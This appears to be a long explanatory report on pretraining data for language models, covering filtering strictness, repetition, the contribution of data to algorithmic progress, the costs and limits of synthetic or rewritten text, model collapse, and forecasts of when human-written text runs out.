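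The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu had a much larger effect. Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour technical papers. They then trained a small model to imitate the ratings and kept every page that it rated 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, the selection raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the model trained on ordinary FineWeb was better at predicting general web pages and social media posts.

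Running the classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $16,000 at October 2026 rental prices, or just over 1 cent per million tokens kept. This is far below the 56-cent ceiling calculated earlier for filtering with a language model, so the main cost of a filter is the text it discards.

### Why a longer run calls for a looser filter

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best filter depends on how long the model is trained. The study used models that match images to captions, not language models. A popular strict filter kept the best 10% of 128 million image–caption pairs.

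When the models trained on 128 million examples, including repeats, each filtered pair came up ten times. The strict filter still did better, by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered collection did better. By then each filtered pair had come up about 35 times, but each unfiltered pair only three or four times.

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal by giving each part of the data its own starting value and its own rate of decay. The error after n examples is

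error = a × n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and the further it is from zero, the more useful the data. It was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the tenth ranked between 30% and 40%. Each time the model repeats the data, b shrinks towards zero, and on pass k + 1 it is its original value × (1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the lower-ranked tenth was on its first pass. For image recognition, the best choice according to the formula was to keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, 20% up to 350 million and 30% beyond that.

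A similar calculation works for text. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of web text, and that tokens in the best 10% are worth three average tokens each, while those in the best 30% are worth two on average. The table uses Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text to give the value of each run in billions of fresh, average tokens.

| Length of training run | Keep the best 10% | Keep the best 30% | Keep everything |
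|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 233 | 190 | 100 |
| 300 billion | 415 | 466 | 287 |
| 1 trillion | 479 | 856 | 777 |
| 3 trillion | 480 | 959 | 1,383 |

In the shortest run, the strict filter performs best despite ten passes over the same text. By 1 trillion tokens it requires 100 passes, and further training adds almost nothing. The values of three and two are assumptions, and a different filter would change the run lengths at which one option overtakes another. The formula also ignores the damage that very heavy repetition can do. Including it would make the strict filter look worse in the long runs.

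### Tests on language models

Ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat one pass over ten times as much loosely filtered text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found this in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* by comparing DCLM-Baseline with the larger collection its classifier had selected it from. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The result depended on stronger weight decay. Doubling it raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, though a single pass over 252 billion fresh filtered tokens scored 0.550.

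The advantage disappeared when the strictly filtered dataset fell too far below 20 unique tokens per parameter. The comparison also included only one pass over the looser dataset. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the looser dataset would beat many passes over the strict one.

A developer can also repeat the best pages more often than the rest, as the Olmo 3 team did. Fang and colleagues ranked pages by the classifier's score and by the number of copies in the crawls, since pages with many copies tend to be better. Taking one copy of each top-ranked page worked best when they had far more text than they needed, but when they had only about twice what they needed, it was better to include more pages and give the best ones extra copies.

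Repetition isn't the only reason to loosen a filter. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, trained more than 500 models without making multiple passes. Their filter ranks web pages by how closely they resemble questions from chosen tests. The best share of text to keep rose with training compute, C, approximately as

share kept (in %) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

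The estimated best share of text to keep is about 3% for a training budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, 10% for 10²² and 30% for 10²³, although the last figure is an extrapolation. The share rose mostly because the models were larger. It rose much more slowly when a model of fixed size was trained for longer. A small, overtrained model may therefore still need a strict filter, if there is enough good text to train it.

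This trend isn't settled. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the share kept by a more conventional classifier and found no clear relationship with compute after accounting for noise. They suspect the results disagree because the other team relied on extrapolation.

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with unlimited compute should filter at all. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text, applied the five filters in the table above, and trained models of various sizes on each version for as long as it helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on raw text than on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on raw text than on any of the filtered versions.

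Adding documents made of random letters did little lasting harm to large models. Adding real web pages with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, even when the scrambled text was several times as long as the original. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a large model can learn something from it. Mohri and colleagues expect fluent but false text to be much more harmful. In a small check on subjects such as astronomy and biology, they found that web pages supporting the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

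As the pool of tokens grows, raw text needs more compute to overtake text filtered by fixed rules. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass when there were 670 million tokens, three passes when there were 2 billion and ten when there were 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would win at around 10³⁰ FLOP. A run that size would be about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite and would cost $2.7 trillion at October's chip rents. The estimate covers only filtering by fixed rules, so it doesn't show when raw text would beat a dataset as strictly filtered as DCLM-Baseline.

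By contrast, under the formula from Mizrahi and colleagues, the share of text worth keeping would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. One reason for the huge gap is that their starting collection, Nemotron-CC, had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated, so keeping all of it is very different from keeping all of Common Crawl. Removing the worst of the web still makes sense for any budget a developer could afford today, but it is unclear how much of the mediocre text to remove as well.

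### How much progress came from better data?

Researchers who estimate AI progress usually separate growth in compute from everything else, which they call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that much of this algorithmic progress really comes from better data, and proposed testing this by training old and new kinds of model on old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

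In September 2026, researchers published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one public recipe for building and training a model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and on some of them at other budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best way to split the compute between parameters and tokens.

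The researchers compared datasets by the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled that text. They expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of two means that a model needs half as much compute to reach the same score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Average per year |
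|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better models | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 |

Better data therefore saved 3.24 times as much compute as better models. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and for each dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores, and the remaining 12% includes noise as well as any interaction. The figure is less precise because the researchers trained most combinations only once at that budget.

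Multiplying the individual multipliers together gives 44, three times the combined gain the researchers measured, even though the improvements affect test scores independently. Some improvements may help less at the very small budgets where the 2025 combination matches the 2019 score.

The largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is about a hundred-thousandth of what Olmo 3's larger model used. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of text. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that, so the experiment had no shortage of text and couldn't measure the harm from filtering too strictly.

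The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Multiple-choice questions in ordinary English test little knowledge of those fields, and larger models might benefit more from the variety. The datasets could have ranked quite differently on tests of coding or problem-solving.

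The experiment probably also understates the benefit of better models. Many changes since 2019 keep large training runs stable, spread them across many chips or let models handle long documents, and these barely help a tiny model. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, so they think the model multipliers are more uncertain than their error bars suggest.

### A main source of progress, or a one-time gain?

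Another estimate attributes much of the fall in training costs to better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, examines nanochat, a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. The post's rough breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient software and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses, but the figure for data is not far from the 12-fold gain in the September experiment.

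For larger models, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives its author's best guess that better software, including data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2- to 50-fold. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, tenfold annual progress would mean a million-fold gain. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that, so the author suggests that most of the gain may come from data.

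The essay's other explanation is that a few algorithmic changes become more valuable with scale. In one study it cites, replacing an older design with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ gives a factor of more than 20,000. If that extrapolation holds, some apparent progress came from using the same inventions in larger models. The author thinks both explanations matter but isn't convinced that either fully accounts for the numbers. Better data seems the more likely reason capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little.

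In that study, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of an estimated 22,000-fold gain to specific algorithms. But one of them pointed out, in an online discussion of Millidge's essay, that their method uses loss, not performance on practical tests. It therefore can't show how much capabilities have improved because of better data.

Performance on tests has the opposite weakness, because developers can choose data that resembles the tests. Millidge compares this to preparing a child for one exam throughout their upbringing. Mizrahi and colleagues found that their filter cut compute 4.7-fold on average compared with no filtering, but the saving ranged from 1.8-fold on a test of understanding sentences to 10.4-fold on easy science questions. When they selected pages to suit ten particular tests, the resulting model did best on those tests but came third on a different set of 39. Some of the 12-fold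 gain could also come from datasets that match the tests better, and that part would be less useful to someone using the model for other work.

Nearly all the datasets in the September experiment are selections from the same web crawls. This kind of progress would end with a perfect filter, because filtering can't add good pages to a crawl. The gain from selection also seems to shrink as models grow, according to both Mizrahi and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues. It would therefore be a mistake to extend the 1.51-fold annual gain to the largest models or far into the future. Selection was still valuable, though, at 10²³ FLOP, about the compute that Li and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter model.

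The data work that Millidge and the Epoch essay credit includes much more than selection. Developers also build practice tasks, train models on other models' output and pay experts to write examples. The September experiment tested none of these methods separately, so it gives little evidence about how long they can keep improving models. Selection may also speed up if AI systems take over the work, because testing a filter mostly means training small models and comparing their scores.

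Text is already scarce for developers who want both strict selection and long training runs. Keeping the best 10% of Nemotron-CC leaves 630 billion tokens, and a 15-trillion-token run would go through them about 24 times. Nemotron-CC's developers partly avoided the choice between strict selection and long runs by having a model rewrite pages, producing several versions of the best ones. The rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of the collection's 6.3 trillion tokens.

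## Can text written by models replace human text?

A developer short of good text can also have a model write more, and the compute costs little. Nemotron-CC includes pages rewritten by a model, and machine-written text already made up more than half of Olmo 3's midtraining data. It is harder to determine how much a model learns from machine-written text that it wouldn't have learned from the human text alone.

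### What machine-written text costs

A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters uses 3.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. At the price per FLOP calculated earlier, generating a million tokens would cost about one cent.

The real cost is higher, because chips do less useful work when they generate text one token at a time, and the model must also process the source documents. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 14,700 H100-hours to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web pages. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, the computing cost about $40,000. The paper also gives figures for three earlier datasets.

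| Dataset | Writing model | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | $0.08 |
| SYNTH | Specially trained models | 80 billion | 4,000 | $0.14 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Over $1.10 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 | $2.41 |

Paying people the minimum wage to type the same text would cost $1,710 per million tokens, about 20,000 times FinePhrase's $0.08. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the text once costs $1.15 per million tokens, so generating the text with a small model, as FinePhrase did, would add 7%.

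These figures leave out development. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes models trained entirely on SYNTH, reports that producing the final corpus took 6,145 H100-hours, but all the work on the project took 16,044. That total excludes calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced examples for training the smaller models. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that training and running the model that writes the text took 26.7% of the total compute when the final model had 400 million parameters, and 19.2% when it had 1.1 billion.

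Checking and discarding text can cost more than writing it. If writing costs w per token, checking costs c, and the developer keeps a share k, each token kept costs

(w + c) / k

If a 70-billion-parameter model solves 1% of a set of hard problems and checking its solutions is free, the correct ones cost $241 per million tokens, more than twice as much as text from scanned books.

*Human or Synthetic?* gives an example from post-training, where developers need pairs of answers with the better one marked. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model compared each pair 32 times. Comparing the answers therefore took roughly a hundred times as much computation as writing them. Each pair still cost only one or two cents, against an estimated $1.30 for a human comparison.

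The synthetic pairs were cheaper than human comparisons and gave better results for the money at first. Models trained on them made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped improving, probably because every pair came from the same writer and the same judge. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three models tested beat their best result from synthetic pairs at giving helpful answers, but none did at summarising.

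### Where new information can come from

When a model rewrites a document, the facts come mainly from the document. The new version may state them more clearly or turn them into questions and answers. The model can also add things it learned from its own training text, which may be far larger than the dataset it is rewriting. If the model was trained only on that dataset, rewriting can't add facts about the world, but it may still make the existing ones easier to learn.

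Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. An ensemble of models trained on text that a similar model had written from scratch had an estimated limit of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for ordinary models. Training on rewritten documents lowered that limit by at least 0.12. An existing model with 8 billion parameters, trained on much more text, did the rewriting, so some of the gain could have come from its own knowledge. But the gain was larger for a student model five times the size, which had less to learn from the rewriting model. The team also cites an experiment in which a model learned facts better by training on its own rewrites.

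A model can also write textbooks or stories from its own knowledge, given only a topic. Any facts in the text then come from the model's training, as do its errors. The text can help another developer whose data lacks those facts, but it gives the model's own developer no new information about the world. Writing this kind of text may also not be the best use of a large model. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from the data-curation company DatologyAI, models trained partly on Cosmopedia's textbooks and stories averaged 47.1% on 14 tests, while those trained partly on plain summaries of web pages, written by a smaller model, averaged 46.7%.

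Mathematics and code differ from most other text because developers can check the model's answers. A proof checker or a program's tests can reject a wrong answer that the model rated as correct, so each check adds information that the model lacked. If one attempt in 100 passes, identifying it provides about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). If nearly every attempt passes, the check adds almost no information, which is also why practice tasks for reinforcement learning become less useful as the model learns to solve them.

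*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns ordinary training documents into maths exercises. The human text supplies a wide range of subjects, but someone still has to check that the answers are right. FinePhrase includes word problems with worked solutions that nobody checked. In a sample from SmolLM2, the model that generated them, only 68% had complete solutions. Qwen 3 completed all of its solutions, yet models trained on its text performed worse. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to repetitiveness, since 115 of 1,000 Qwen outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The exercises seem to have helped mainly as varied practice in reading and reasoning, not as a source of correct mathematics.

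### How far rewriting can stretch a dataset

Qin and colleagues also used their small Dolma 3 models, which had 14 million to 600 million parameters, to compare rewriting with repetition. They trained some models on up to 64 passes over the same text, and others on one pass over that text mixed with up to 16 rewritten versions of each document. SmolLM2 rewrote the documents as questions, maths problems, FAQs or tables. The researchers then measured each model's loss on Dolma 3 documents kept out of training.

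Their formula gives each of the M repeated or rewritten tokens a value η, as a fraction of a fresh token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηM)^β

The first additional tokens are worth almost as much as fresh ones, but the average value falls as M grows:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*)), where r = M/D

However large M becomes, the total benefit never exceeds R* × D fresh tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repetition has the same shape, with R* fixed at about 15. Qin and colleagues found that a variable ceiling fitted their runs better:

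R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, ρ is −0.42, σ is −0.41 and the natural logarithm of K is 10.93. For rewriting, the values are −1.52, −1.30 and 30.50. All four exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as the model gets larger and as it has more fresh text per parameter. The fall is much steeper for rewriting. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the constants give these ceilings:

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Most that repetition can add | Most that rewriting can add |
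|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 14 times the fresh text | 35 times |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 60 billion | 2 times | 0.09 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 140 billion | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

For the 600-million-parameter model, a rewritten token would be worth about 0.54 of a fresh token when there are equal numbers of each, while a repeated token would be worth about 0.89. With four times as many rewritten tokens as fresh ones, the average value of a rewritten token drops to 0.18.

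Qin and colleagues conclude from this that the common rule of four passes suits only models of around 3 billion parameters trained near the compute-optimal point, and that larger models and larger datasets call for fewer. They prefer rewriting for models of up to 600 million parameters with little text, and expect it to be ineffective from 7 billion parameters upwards. The pass counts are approximate. They are meant to give 90% of the maximum benefit, but by the printed constants a 3-billion-parameter model would need closer to six passes than four to reach that level.

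The advice for models with 7 billion parameters calls for caution because it extrapolates to almost twelve times the size of the largest model in the data. When the team fitted the formula only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, its typical error in predicting the loss of larger models was about 8%. On a loss of 3, that would be about 0.24, which is more than most of the gains discussed here.

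The constants also imply that, for a fixed dataset, the ceiling for rewriting rises only slightly with the model's size, so the steep fall in the table comes from the growing amount of text. The fall is so steep that more source material makes rewriting less useful even in absolute terms. For a model with 600 million parameters, rewriting can add the equivalent of up to 18 billion tokens when there are 3 billion fresh tokens, but only up to 5 billion when there are 30 billion. Heavy rewriting may have pulled the models towards quizzes and tables and away from the ordinary documents used to measure loss. If so, the ceiling is partly due to this mix of styles and not to rewriting in general.

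The comparison leaves out the compute used to write the text. Writing a token with SmolLM2 takes about 19 times as much compute as training a 30-million-parameter model on it, but 8% as much as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. Rewriting therefore adds the most compute relative to training for small models, where its advantage under the formula is greatest, unless the developer trains many models on the same text.

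### Why other experiments find larger gains

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on machine-written textbooks was clearly worse.

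DatologyAI reports a similar gain for larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of its mixture matched the test scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, a 7.7-fold reduction in training tokens. Compared with a mixture containing Nemotron-CC's rewritten text, the reduction was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so it benefits from a favourable comparison.

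Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, and rewriting raised their average scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points. For comparison, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on good web text scored about 14. But every model was trained on only 21 billion tokens, or about 3.4 per parameter for the largest, and rewriting may help less after longer training. Kang and colleagues did find signs that rewriting helps less as models grow, since a smaller share of rewritten text worked best for larger models.

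The choice of writer isn't a promising explanation either. Qin and colleagues used the same writer as FinePhrase, and chose their styles from an earlier version of that research. A larger writer rarely helps much:

- Niklaus and colleagues found little gain beyond 1 billion parameters for most instructions, although one complicated instruction worked better with 4 billion.
- *BeyondWeb* reports diminishing returns beyond 3 billion.
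- Kang and colleagues found that a writer with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse.

The text used for comparison matters more. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text from Common Crawl, so rewriting also cleaned it up. They drew the documents for rewriting from the same huge archive, so their models weren't short of text. Qin and colleagues started with text that the Olmo team had already filtered, and asked how much more a model could learn from a fixed amount of it. Rewriting can greatly improve mediocre text even if it doesn't help a model learn much more from a limited supply of excellent text.

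In one FinePhrase experiment, a model trained only on high-quality web pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of those pages with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 13.0, while low-quality pages in their original form gave 8.8. By rewriting, a developer can therefore use some of the text that a strict filter would discard, including any facts in it that the better pages lack.

The measured benefit of rewritten text also depends on the test. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test in which a model answers questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over a strong web dataset, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Adding ordinary web text to the rewritten text recovered much of the loss on HellaSwag. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an early study of the method, attributes part of its gain to the resemblance between the rewritten text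 and the tests. A model trained on millions of short questions and answers has an advantage on tests in that format, and users who ask for something else may see less benefit.

But evaluation can't be the full explanation. In Qin and colleagues' runs, models with the same loss had similar test scores, whether they had trained on repeated or rewritten text. Those models were small, and some of the tests may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

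The results conflict most directly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of good web text. In DatologyAI's tests, such a model scored an average of 45.5% after training on the text twice, and 49.2% after training once on the text and once on a rewritten version. It scored 46.2% after training on 20 billion tokens of fresh text, though that comparison was less strictly controlled. By Qin and colleagues' constants, repeating the text should lower loss more than rewriting it, because a repeated token is worth 0.89 of a fresh one and a rewritten token 0.65. DatologyAI's model is barely larger than theirs, so the difference must come mainly from the instructions given to the rewriting model, the source text or the measure of success. Measuring both loss and test scores on the same models would help to decide which.

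Rewriting can also lower the loss on ordinary web text, where resembling an exam doesn't help. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents, plus up to 32 rewrites of each document. They tuned the number of passes and the share of rewritten text, whereas Qin and colleagues allowed only one pass when they used rewrites. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much human text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this multiple to 1.64, and inserting explanations between the parts of the original document raised it to 1.80.

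These results don't contradict the ceiling, because Qin and colleagues also expect rewriting to do better than repetition when there is less than one fresh token per parameter. Still, the 32 versions came to about 3.7 billion tokens and replaced only 96 million tokens of human text, or about 39 machine-written tokens for each human one. If the cost of writing grows in proportion to the size of the model that writes the text, the rewritten tokens would cost about $1,500, compared with $9,600 for 96 million tokens of scanned books. But the developer would also have to pay for much longer training on the rewritten text.

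### A large model trained without synthetic text

Rewriting is now common in training large models. According to DatologyAI, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report substantial use of it or meaningful gains from it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the opposite approach. Its model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. The pretraining data contained 30 trillion tokens and no text generated by language models, and the midtraining data came from the same collection. The team also tried to remove AI-generated pages. When it used a language model to extract text from difficult web pages, the model could keep or delete passages but couldn't write new ones.

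As a design principle, Microsoft AI avoids machine-written text as a source of general knowledge. It wants the model to learn its abilities from human knowledge, and argues that abilities copied from another model are harder to steer and less robust. The team still trains the model on its own work when they can score the result. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output.

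Microsoft compared its base model with Kimi K2, which is about the same size. Microsoft's model had 0.2% to 1.5% lower loss per byte on four sets of unseen text, covering code, question-answering, science and mathematics. A developer can therefore build a competitive model without rewritten pretraining text. But the models also differ in design and in their human text, and Microsoft chose the tests, one of which used the code of its own training software. The comparison can't show whether adding rewritten text would have improved Microsoft's model.

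Microsoft also had less need for model-written text than most developers. Its collection contained 29.2 trillion unique tokens, and the training run used only about half of the general web text. Mathematics was scarcer, with 0.3 trillion unique tokens, and the model trained on them more than five times on average. Rewriting might have helped there, but Microsoft preferred to repeat the data, with a limit of eight passes over any dataset.

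### Model collapse

A different danger arises if each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text exactly. If the model writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A successor trained only on those documents can't learn it or pass it on. Rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear first, and each generation's mistakes become part of the next one's training text.

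In a 2023 preprint, revised and published in *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text written by the one before. Later generations were worse at predicting real text, and their output came to include sentences that the original model would hardly ever have produced. The researchers called this decline model collapse. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original human text in each generation's training data.

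Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already replied to the preprint in April 2024, arguing that collapse depends on throwing the old text away. They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model, in two cases. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the new text joins all the earlier data, the output of round n is only 1/n of the collection, and it adds 1/n² as much error. The total error then approaches

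1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error after the first round, however many rounds follow. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. This is closer to what developers do, since they still have web crawls from before 2022. A limit on the error doesn't make synthetic text as good as human text, however.

Also in 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues reported a more pessimistic result, that even 1% of synthetic text in a dataset can cause collapse. However, they used "collapse" in a milder sense, to mean that adding more data eventually stops improving the model. Their theory covers simple statistical models, and their language experiments used a small model trained on children's stories.

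Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, but at a much larger scale. Mixtures containing rewritten web text showed no sign of collapse, and in the team's fitted curves every mixture of human and synthetic text had a lower final loss than unfiltered web text alone. But textbooks that a model wrote from what it had learned in training often raised the loss on other kinds of text, especially in small datasets, roughly as the theory predicts. These results are consistent with the different sources of the facts, because a model that rewrites web text gets new human material with every document.

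Keeping old text preserves what people wrote before machine-written pages became common, but it can't provide human writing about subjects that didn't exist then. A developer can test machine-written examples in a new programming language by running them, but explanations of why people use the language, or what goes wrong in practice, still have to come from someone who has used it.

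## How are forecasts of running out of text made?

A forecast of when human-written text will run out compares the stock of usable text with the amount used in the largest training run. The stock grows slowly and training runs have grown very fast, so at some point the two are equal. The best-known forecasts come from Villalobos and colleagues, most of them researchers at Epoch AI, who published one in 2022 and revised it heavily in 2024.

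In these forecasts, text "runs out" when a single training run uses as much text as the whole usable stock. That text remains available for any developer to train on, but developers can no longer increase the amount of human text used for each new model at the old rate.

### The 2022 version

In 2022, developers relied heavily on books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and carefully selected web pages. Villalobos and colleagues called such text high-quality and estimated its quantity separately from everything else. They began with three sources that they could count:

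- 10 to 30 million digital books, at 100,000 words each, together with a second estimate based on publishing rates, gave 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words.
- Up to 170 million scientific papers, at about 6,000 words each, gave 0.6 to 1 trillion.
- Public code on GitHub gave the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion.

These sources made up 30–50% of the best training datasets of the time. The team scaled up from that share and estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens), with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words. They expected it to grow by 4–5% a year, in line with the world economy, because professionals write much of it.

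The largest training dataset already had about 2 trillion words, and datasets had been doubling roughly every 16 months. One projection extended that trend. Another used the Chinchilla rule to calculate how much text developers would want as their compute grew.

| Stock | Median date if the past trend continues | Median date based on compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 (90% interval 2023–2025) | early 2024 (2023–2025) |
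| All text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |

The team summarised the first row as exhaustion before 2026. The second row is much less certain, because the estimates of all text ranged from about 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words. The team thought one rich company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together could get a quadrillion. Reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, phone calls and meetings.

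Two findings from 2023 undermined the estimate for high-quality text. The first was that filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, so developers didn't need to keep books and papers at a third or more of the mix. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this increased the stock fivefold. The second was that models could be trained on the same text more than once, which added another factor of two to five. The usable stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, but the expected date of exhaustion moved only from 2024 to 2028.

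### How much text is there?

The 2024 version, *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), starts with the number of web pages in Google's index. Google doesn't publish this number, so the team inferred it from word frequencies. If 1% of pages in a large sample of the web contain a certain word, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Repeating this with 100 words gave a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

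An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 440 trillion tokens. Once the team allowed for the uncertainty in each number, the central estimate rose to 510 trillion. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of about 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, which had collected 75 billion distinct web addresses.

| Text | Central estimate, in tokens | 95% interval |
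|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Web pages indexed by Google | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

Other estimates are similar. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. That page count is higher than 75 billion because Common Crawl visits many addresses repeatedly.

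Three adjustments turn the 510 trillion tokens into a usable stock. The first is growth, which the team put at 0–10% a year. Google's index had fluctuated for a decade without clearly growing, even though the number of internet users was growing by about 1.8% a year and Wikipedia by 2.6%. Old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, since 2–16% of links break each year. Google may also limit the size of its index or miss much of the growth outside Western countries.

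The second adjustment is for quality. The team assumed that developers would keep 10–40% of the text after filtering. The third is for repetition, which can make the remaining text worth up to five times as much. Taking geometric midpoints of 20% for filtering and 3.16 for a two- to fivefold gain from repetition gives

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.16 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues put the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the ranges above are 95% intervals, the size of the web accounts for roughly three-quarters of the uncertainty (measured on a logarithmic scale), and filtering and repetition account for the rest.

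### How much text will the largest model use?

The largest datasets in early 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Extending that trend gives 24 trillion tokens in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, and over 300 trillion in 2028.

The trend depended on a rapid rise in spending on chips, which may not continue at the same pace. The team therefore also projected the compute of the largest training run, C, and calculated how much text would suit it. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6 × N × D becomes C = 6D²/20, or

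D = √(20C/6)

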